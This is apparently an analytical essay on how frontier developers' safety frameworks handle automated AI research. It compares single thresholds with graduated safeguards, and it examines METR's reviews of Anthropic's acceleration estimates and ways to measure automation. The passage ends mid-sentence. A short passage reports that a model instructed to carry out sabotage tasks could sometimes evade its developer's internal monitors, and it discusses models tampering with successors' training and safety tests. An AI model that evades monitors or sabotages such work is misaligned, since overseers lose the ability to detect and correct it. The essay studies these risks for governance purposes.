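# Graduated safeguards for the automation of AI research

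## AI research automation and the thresholds now in force

AI research automation is the transfer of AI development work to AI systems, including writing the code for a new model, running experiments, finding faults and, eventually, deciding what to try next. The term covers both the share of the work that AI systems do and how independently they do it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models, each work under a published safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from the company's models. All three frameworks treat automated AI research as a severe risk, and they mostly handle it with thresholds, below which no extra duties apply and above which the full set does. Graduated safeguards would instead increase duties of security, oversight and disclosure as the measured level of automation rises. No developer appears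 to run a complete graduated scheme yet.

### What building a model involves

A frontier model begins with pretraining, in which a large neural network learns to predict text. Post-training then uses examples and trial and error to teach the network to follow instructions and use tools. Researchers work on both stages in a repeating loop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists the steps: proposing a change, building a test of whether it helps, setting up the experiment at scale, looking for bugs and safety problems, and adding whatever worked to the next training run.

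Coding is the part of AI research that AI has most visibly taken over. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. In June the agents were still doing less work than the humans, so the ratio at least tripled in about two months. Use is very uneven. Help Net Security reported that the median researcher with coding agents uses more than $600 worth of model use a day at API prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 worth. None of these figures measures the value of the work, since an agent can spend a long time on something that is later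 discarded.

Automation has advanced less in other parts of the loop. Anthropic compares the model's progress to an employee's career, in which people first carry out tasks that someone else has specified, later design the approach to a given goal, and at the most senior levels decide which problems are worth working on. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its target for an "automated AI researcher", which could set its own research questions, is March 2028.

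OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of individual research skills. The company's new model, Astra, scored 78.05% on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra also did well at writing low-level code for OpenAI's own chips, and it beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single processor. OpenAI cautioned that the small-model result does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate a pretraining run at frontier scale.

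### Why developers treat automation as a danger

The most general worry is speed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that automated AI research could accelerate capabilities so much that every other threat the company tracks, such as help with biological weapons, would also develop very quickly. The same acceleration makes theft more serious. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how an attacker who steals a model that can do AI research could, with enough computing power, use it to build far stronger models.

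Human oversight could weaken at the same time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a pace of research at which new risks emerge faster than the company's current practices can find and reduce them. Anthropic also raises the possibility that AI systems will do much of the research behind risk assessments, in which case the people who sign off on a model would be relying on evidence that a model produced.

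A model that works inside an AI company has opportunities to tamper with its successors' training and deployment and with the results of safety tests. Anthropic thinks that, in the near term, this kind of sabotage is mostly a concern for AI systems used heavily within AI companies. The evidence so far concerns models' ability to commit sabotage more than their inclination to do so. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. In ordinary alignment tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions.

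Weak oversight and tampering could get worse even in a laboratory whose progress had not sped up, because they depend on how much of the work AI does and what access it has while doing it. Other threats arrive early only if progress speeds up.

### Safety frameworks as if-then commitments

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first one followed that September. The core of such a policy is an if-then commitment. If a model has a particular capability that the developer can look for, the developer must have a set of safeguards in place before releasing the model, using it internally or continuing to train it. The appeal is that people can agree now on what to do if a capability appears, even if they disagree about how dangerous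 AI will be.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, is a good example of graduated safeguards. Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough from every threshold, or if they had passed one and the company had already put the stronger safeguards in place.

OpenAI has had to act on a commitment of this type in cybersecurity. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical, and Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for hacking ability. OpenAI encrypted the model's saved versions, extended monitoring to all its tool use, and paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards. It released Astra in September 2026, after these changes.

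Anthropic has since loosened its commitments about what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, because if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to specify the argument a developer should be able to make about the level of risk.

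### What the three frameworks now require

Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. Google's is version 3.1, from April 17, 2026, and covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company is revising its framework, but *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, still rates models under the existing one.

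| Developer and level | Condition on what AI can do | Condition on speed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D (either condition is enough) | Replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly due to automation | Ambitious security projects, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments, a Risk Report with outside review |
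| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer as assistant to every researcher, against a 2024 baseline | None | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical (either condition is enough) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | One model generation's gain in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
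| Google, acceleration level 1 | None | Use of the model has pushed progress substantially above historical rates | Security level 3 |
| Google, automation level 1 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | None | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |

Google's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research institute, for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At level 3, Google envisions measures such as preventing any one person from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 adds isolation of the weights and stronger data center security. Google acknowledges that level 4 may slow innovation considerably, which is partly why it wants the rest of the field to adopt it too.

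Anthropic's speed condition has three parts. First, the company must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

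The thresholds are hard to compare across companies. Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the rate of progress, and OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at five times. OpenAI gives the example of a model generation that takes four weeks, which implies that one took about twenty weeks in 2024. Google does not quantify "substantially". The replacement conditions also differ. A model that could do everyone's job at four times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's condition but not Google's. OpenAI's condition has no cost limit and no criterion for "superhuman", and the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out the missing criterion.

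OpenAI's position in mid-2026 shows why such wording matters. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of the family's three models High for self-improvement. By mid-August, the company's agents were logging more than three workdays for every human workday. Both can be true because the High level describes an assistant as useful as a good mid-career engineer, and a count of agent-workdays does not measure how useful the agents are. A reader who saw only the workday figure would probably have guessed that OpenAI had crossed its first threshold. Astra's debugging score in September was also below OpenAI's indicative mark for High.

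The uncertainty is more open at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Whether Anthropic has crossed the current threshold is now disputed.

### Share of work, productivity and rate of progress

Much of the confusion about these thresholds comes from treating three quantities as one. The share of work automated is the proportion of AI development that AI systems do. Researcher productivity is how much research a person gets done in a given time with AI's help. The rate of progress is how fast the resulting models improve.

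The share of research work automated, the gain in researcher productivity and the gain in research speed can be very different. Suppose an experiment takes ten hours of a researcher's work and then ten hours on a cluster of chips. If AI does eight of the researcher's ten hours of work almost instantly, 80% of the research work is automated. The researcher now spends two hours per experiment instead of ten, so productivity rises fivefold. But the experiment still takes twelve hours, down from twenty, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. If the chips were already busy day and night, the laboratory could not run any more experiments than before.

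OpenAI expects that, as automation progresses, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck in its research. It expects computing power to be another constraint. The number of experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026. The rise coincided with heavier use of its coding agent, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, so the record cannot be attributed to the agent alone.

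Version 3.0 of Anthropic's own policy was open to the same confusion. It described the threshold as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take as a doubling of either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

The current version has a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power for training and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplied together, that is a 9-fold "effective scale-up": the year's progress is worth as much as a 9-fold increase in computing power with the old algorithms. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

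3 × 3 = 9 in a normal year, and 9 × 9 = 81 in a year at double the rate.

The answer is 81 rather than 18 because the gains compound. An 18-fold scale-up would equal only about 1.3 years of progress at the normal rate. On the same illustrative arithmetic, a year at five times the normal rate, the pace in OpenAI's Critical condition, would mean a scale-up of about 59,000-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress. Twice as much research effort could therefore produce well under an 81-fold scale-up in a year.

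Each of the three quantities appears in a different part of the frameworks. The replacement conditions concern the share of work, in the extreme case in which AI does all the work. OpenAI's High level is closest to productivity, since it describes the help each researcher gets. The speed conditions concern the rate of progress, and Anthropic narrowed its own in July 2026. It decided that the threshold is not met when AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall rate stays flat or falls because other sources of progress are drying up. Its reason was that the trend might continue without accelerating.

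That reading is reasonable if the goal is to prevent runaway acceleration, but it leaves a gap. A company could hand most of its research to AI, see no change in its overall rate of progress, and stay below Anthropic's threshold until the models could replace the entire research staff. Meanwhile, the opportunities for tampering would grow.

### From a line to a slope

AI research is being automated task by task, which makes it hard to decide where to set a threshold. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code went from a few percent to more than 80% in a little over a year. Any point in that rise could serve as a threshold, but it is difficult to argue that the danger was different in kind just below and just above it. Tasks are also automated at different rates. A model can write most of a company's code and fix many of its bugs while people still choose nearly all of the research questions.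 Full replacement of the staff is a clear threshold, but it comes at the end of the process. Anthropic says that the onset of dramatic self-improvement, which its threshold is supposed to capture, has proven difficult to pin down in practice.

Graduated safeguards are duties that grow as a measured level rises, either continuously or in several steps. In a continuous version, people might have to review more AI-written code with every increase in the share of code that AI writes. In a stepped version, the duties would become stricter at each of several set levels, for example four or five.

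Parts of a graduated system already exist. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and describes High as a point by which its investments in safety research and security should be well advanced. In April 2026 Google introduced "tracked" capability levels below its main thresholds, with proportionately lighter measures. The level relevant to research automation covers a model's understanding of its own situation and its ability to get around basic oversight. A model that reaches it must undergo periodic risk assessments that also cover high-risk internal use. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it has not yet added any for automated research.

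There are also proposals that nobody has adopted. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI wants all leading developers to accept a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

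A graduated scheme needs a measure that determines how strict its duties are. One such measure is automation, with duties increasing as AI does more of the research and works more independently. This suits the dangers of weak oversight and tampering, because each additional task that AI does without close supervision is another place where something could go wrong unnoticed. Monitoring, logging and human review are natural duties to scale this way.

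Anthropic once had a rule that partly tied its duties to the rate of AI progress. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every 4-fold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. A 4-fold increase takes about seven and a half months at 9-fold growth a year, but under four months if the rate of progress doubles to 81-fold growth a year. The computing-power trigger would therefore have doubled the frequency of testing without any revision to the policy. The current policy mainly follows a fixed schedule, with a Risk Report every three to six months and extra analyses when a significantly more capable or riskier model appears. If the rate of progress doubled, each regular report would have to cover twice as much change.

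Duties proportional to risk depend on how likely serious harm is, given a model's abilities, its inclinations and the existing safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) adopts this principle when it says that its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". In theory, this is the most sensible of the three approaches, because a heavily automated laboratory with well-tested monitoring may be safer than a less automated one with none, and it seems odd to burden it more. But risk cannot be measured directly from activity logs. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and the company that makes the judgment is also the one that would face stricter duties if it judged the risk to be high. Automation has the opposite problem, since OpenAI calls its figures on agent use relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret. A workable scheme will probably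 have to use automation and acceleration as proxies for risk, and accept that each will sometimes be wrong.

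## What goes wrong when everything depends on one line

Anthropic and METR disagreed twice in 2026 about Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Both times, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. In May it objected to the evidence behind that conclusion, and in November it objected to how Anthropic had described an estimate that was very close to the threshold.

### The survey behind the February report

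In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so was not close to automating AI research. Anthropic understood AI research better than other fields and treated it as an early sign of what models could do elsewhere. Most of the company's tests of autonomy were no longer informative because models were already scoring near the top, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

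METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* directs its main criticism at that survey. Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Even sixteen answers of "unlikely" would therefore have been a poor basis for calling the risk very low.

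When Anthropic surveyed employees on whether the model met the threshold, five at first gave an answer other than no. Anthropic wrote to those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, so in METR's view it had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also disliked the survey's framing. Anthropic told employees in the title and first line that it would use the survey to decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and the key table had a heading about capabilities the company did not expect to see. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, although it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

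METR also objected that Anthropic had treated the absence of full automation as enough to call the risk low, even though AI could speed up progress dramatically before it automated everything. METR gave the example of a laboratory in which AI systems do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyze the results, while humans still decide the overall direction. Research there would not be fully automated, but AI capabilities could be improving far faster than before.

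METR agreed with the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. This is a slightly uncomfortable basis for agreement, because a company doesn't have months of public use to draw on when it decides whether to release a model, and never will for a model it keeps to itself.

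### Just under two

By August the argument had moved from whether AI could replace researchers to how fast AI was improving. The speed condition in Anthropic's threshold requires capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in April and again on July 8. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers models as of July 15, lists the new version among the changes to the company's policy. The July change, which dealt with flat or falling rates, probably made no difference because Anthropic's rate was rising.

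*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI caused the 2025 speedup, but it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since.

METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

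The public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was true of that estimate, but a reader could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.6. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

It helps to see how small the difference is. A year at 1.97 times the earlier rate falls short of a year at double the rate by about 11 days' worth of former progress. On the 9-fold arithmetic in Anthropic's policy, the two rates compare like this:

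9^1.97 ≈ 76-fold at 1.97 times the normal rate, and 9^2 = 81-fold at double the rate.

Nobody can measure AI progress that finely. The central figure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was also about two, and Brinsa reports that the evaluators would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including more of Anthropic's unreleased models moved an estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That change is more than six times the gap between 1.97 and 2. After METR published its findings, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

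In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, so a model should cross it before the worst dangers arrive. METR and Anthropic also disagreed less than this might suggest, since most of the relevant researchers at both leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

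### What depended on the answer

Anthropic's scaling policy ties many plans to a yes on whether the line has been crossed. Besides the security projects, the company plans to have AI search the logs of its development work for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Many of these plans also appear in its safety roadmap, which Anthropic describes as containing public goals rather than hard commitments. A yes would have increased the pressure on Anthropic to carry out the plans in the roadmap without strictly binding it to do so.

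The rule on outside review is firmer. It applies when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has judged past the threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot tell whether they agree with it. Anthropic must then show an almost complete version to at least one outside reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days.

Anthropic did not think it had crossed the threshold in August, so this rule did not apply. METR reviewed the report anyway, as part of its broader study of acceleration at the company. But the rule is awkward because an outsider needs private evidence to check whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic only has to hand over that evidence after deciding that it has. The only way around this is for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's governance structure, to request a review, which it can do at any time.

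The most serious consequence is a possible delay. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under a similar commitment, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must match their standard before it continues. A yes in August would have required Anthropic to work out whether either commitment applied, which a no made unnecessary. A yes would not have caused a delay by itself, since both commitments depend on what competitors are doing.

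### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, which show how quickly the answer could change. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had already missed one until afterward, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, it also said that it might rewrite the policy. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

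One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The policy allows for this with the words "observe or expect". There is good reason to include expectations, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for the scores would always be late. But expectations give outsiders little to check. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected from them. It moved from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days without publishing a measurement above 2.

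Cotra (2026) had already reached the same answer in a different way, arguing on November 6 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had passed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study and was giving a personal opinion. The argument relied on METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing speedup. This does not contradict the researchers who leaned toward no, since they were talking about July.

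But if the models had crossed the line by July 15, as METR thought plausible, Anthropic would have taken 118 days to announce it. At double the earlier rate of progress, its models would have advanced as much in that time as they previously did in nearly eight months. Such a delay could happen without bad faith, although a developer has obvious reasons to prefer the lower reading of an ambiguous number.

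### A line that comes too late

OpenAI has the opposite problem. The forum post that criticized the missing definition of "superhuman" also argues that a great deal would happen before OpenAI met the speed condition for its Critical level, which is five times the 2024 pace for several months. The critic takes "several" to mean six months and assumes that progress stops accelerating once it reaches five times the old rate. The arithmetic for the six months is easy to check:

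6 months × 5 = 30 months, or 2.5 years of progress at the 2024 rate.

The critic's figure of about three years makes sense if it includes the climb from normal speed to five times normal speed. A rate that rises steadily from 1 to 5 averages 3, so a two-month climb would add six months of progress at the former rate and bring the total to three years. A one-year climb would add three years and bring the total to 5.5. So the critic's estimate is low unless the acceleration is very sudden. The estimate also depends on the meaning of "several", which OpenAI has not defined. If it means three months at full speed, the figure before counting the climb is only 15 months.

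The critic's calculation also leaves out that a company whose models improved at four times the 2024 rate would never meet this condition, however long it continued. OpenAI's High level would bring in security controls much earlier, but OpenAI commits to halting development only at Critical. A company might first meet the other Critical condition, a superhuman research-scientist agent, but the critic thinks that condition is late too, because by then a model already does AI research better than the best humans.

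Waiting a few months makes a company less likely to stop work over a false alarm, since a single unusually good model can look like a change in the trend. But the faster progress is, the more AI advances during the wait. At five times the 2024 rate, a one-month wait allows as much progress as five months did in 2024.

The critic proposes an earlier halt, decided by an independent body, when AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, with a 50% success rate. I think this would improve the timing and clarity, but it still ties a halt to one line. An estimate of seven weeks would lead to the same argument that Anthropic and METR had about 1.97.

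### Why several smaller steps would help

A developer with a single line has to choose where to put it. If the line is low, as Anthropic's is, the company reaches it while the evidence is still ambiguous. If it is high, as OpenAI's is, the evidence should be much clearer when the company reaches it, but a lot of progress will already have happened.

The choice is hard because the duties attached to the line are so different. Better logs are fairly cheap, and a company loses little if it turns out not to have needed them. Stopping a training run is expensive. It would be reasonable to start logging on a modest suspicion that research is accelerating and to require much stronger evidence before stopping a run, but with a single line, the same evidence has to trigger both.

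Suppose a company's estimates of acceleration follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and all its extra duties begin at a single threshold of 2. Without other evidence, an estimate of 1.97 means about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2, and an estimate of 2.03 means about a 54% chance. The company knows almost the same thing in both cases, but it has no extra duties in the first and all of them in the second.

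Now suppose the same duties come in four equal steps, at 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. At 1.97 the company already has three quarters of them, and at 2.03 it has all of them. People could still argue about which side of 2 the company is on, but only the last quarter of the duties would depend on the answer. If the company measured 1.97 when the true value was 2.2, it would be missing only that quarter.

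The steps would also start the duties sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the dispute in November. In the invented scheme, half of the duties would have applied by then. Some of them benefit a lot from an early start, because a company cannot create complete logs of work it has already done, and ambitious security research takes time to produce anything useful.

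Anthropic has had something like this before. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. The current policy has a single threshold for automated research. The older version was not clearly a success, because an early threshold does not help much if the company cannot tell whether a model has reached it. The February survey was about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, which is very close to the lower of the two levels, and Anthropic found even that hard to answer convincingly.

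Steps do not fix a bad baseline either. If the baseline period was unusually slow, a company will overestimate its acceleration at every step. Four steps also give people four things to disagree about, though less depends on each one.

### Publishing the estimate and keeping the line

A defender of the single threshold could say that Anthropic's problem in August was mostly bad reporting. If Anthropic had published the 1.97 with a realistic range, everybody would have known that it was roughly at the threshold. Journalists and employees could have asked what it was doing about that, and nobody would have had to design new rules. Likewise, in February Anthropic could have asked its staff for percentages and published all the answers. Some of METR's recommendations were of this kind, such as a larger sample and an answer option closer to "very low", for example a chance below 1%.

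Anthropic already reports another risk on a graded scale. In August it raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers could see that the risk had risen somewhat without knowing whether the company had crossed a threshold.

A single line also has an advantage, because people notice when a company crosses it. Anthropic's announcement on November 10 meant something because the company had said in advance what would count as crossing it. If duties rose smoothly with every small increase in the estimate, Anthropic might never have to announce anything.

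I find this reply convincing for the August report but much less so for the duties. Better reporting would have corrected the impression that Anthropic was well below 2. But a published estimate of 1.97 would still have been below 2, so the rule requiring outside review would still not have applied. Better reporting would also do little about OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI could honestly publish an acceleration of 4 and still not meet its own speed condition.

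A company could try to fix this by treating the threshold as crossed whenever its range of plausible values includes 2. METR's upper value of 3 is 1.5 times its central estimate of 2. If the range kept the same proportions at lower speeds, its upper end would reach 2 when the central estimate was about 1.33, so the full set of duties, including the possible delay, would begin when progress was estimated to be only a third faster than before. Anthropic's early policy had a similar safety margin, a 6-fold buffer in its testing method. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because it did not think the science of evaluations was mature enough to determine how large such a buffer should be.

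The estimate is worth publishing whichever system a company uses, because outsiders cannot check a graduated scheme without knowing the number that sets the duties. Publishing it should also be the easier change. Anthropic already had the figures in August, and confidentiality does not seem to have been a lasting obstacle, because the company had the right to remove non-public information from METR's November review and left the 1.97 in.

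## Measuring how much of the research AI does

The argument over the 1.97 figure was about speed, which a company can estimate only by comparing its progress with an earlier trend. Outsiders have trouble checking such an estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The extent of automation should be easier to observe because it concerns a laboratory's daily work, such as who writes the code, who notices that a training run has failed, and who decides what to do about it. These observations are hard to combine into an overall measure.

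### A task list for AI research

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks. For the American economy they use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first listed task is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That covers nearly everything an AI engineer does, so it is too broad to show which parts of the work AI has taken over.

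*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is a first attempt at a more detailed list of tasks for AI research alone. It divides the work into over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running things, analyzing results, and communicating them. The "run" category includes monitoring training runs, keeping computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service for users reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also tried to be more precise about tasks that take research judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about that kind of work.

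Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below illustrates the scale with invented examples of watching a training run.

| Level | Meaning | Watching a training run (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the charts and restarts the run after a crash |
| 1, marginal | Handy now and then for lookups or brainstorming, but the work doesn't change | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
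| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarizes the logs, and the engineer checks them and finds the fault |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a human makes the decisions | An agent traces a fault to bad data, and the engineer chooses the fix |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises and approves | An agent told to keep the run healthy finds the fault and prepares a fix for approval |
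| 5, autonomous | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | An agent repairs and resumes the run overnight, and nobody looks until it ends |

Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested settings one at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. It looks like level 4 work rather than level 5, because an engineer had to hand Claude the problem. But a rating should cover the whole task, so if Claude needed close direction on most crashes, the right rating would still be 3. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that companies could improve on them with internal benchmarks.

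### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic's August figures were that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026) and at least "collaborates" on over 90%. On Epoch AI's scale, "leads" is level 4 and "collaborates" is level 3, where a person still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. If little of the work was fully autonomous, roughly two thirds of it was at level 3.

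OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It calculates agent-workdays by adding up the agents' running time and dividing by eight hours, so four agents that run in parallel for eight hours count as four workdays.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. A category's share of tokens doesn't show how much of that work AI does, because some kinds of work take much more text than others. A decision about which project to fund might take a page, while the code for the project might take thousands. Planning would be a tiny fraction of the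 tokens even if AI did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems is better evidence that AI doesn't do all the planning.

A third analysis comes closer to measuring how independently agents work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may make the success rates too high if vague research problems are both harder to solve and harder to judge.

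On a similar measure from Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's AI judge counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. Many of OpenAI's successes on longer tasks would probably count as failures under that rule, so the two companies' success rates can't be compared directly.

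Google counts code changes, and in October 2026 it reported that about 88% of them still needed a human to steer or contribute. A one-line fix and a new training system presumably each count as one change. A change that a human steered could also be level 4, where a person supervises and corrects the work. So the 88% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26% or show that Google is less automated.

OpenAI has one piece of evidence that depends less on definitions. Its researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours for struggling experimenters. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. This evidence is hard to turn into a score, but one would expect people to ask each other for help less often if the agents were really doing the work.

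Outsiders mostly have to rely on what AI companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### The trouble with counting code

The share of code that AI writes would be a bad basis for duties, though it is easy to measure and understand. At Anthropic, where that share passed 80%, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

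METR (2026) offers some possible explanations in a July note on Anthropic's researchers. AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. It might be speeding people up enormously on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also be producing code of no research value because it's fun.

An invented example puts the first two together. An engineer still writes 100 lines a day, as before, and AI adds another 700. Output has risen eightfold, and AI's share of the code is 87.5%. Now suppose that AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be and that all of it is the low-value kind:

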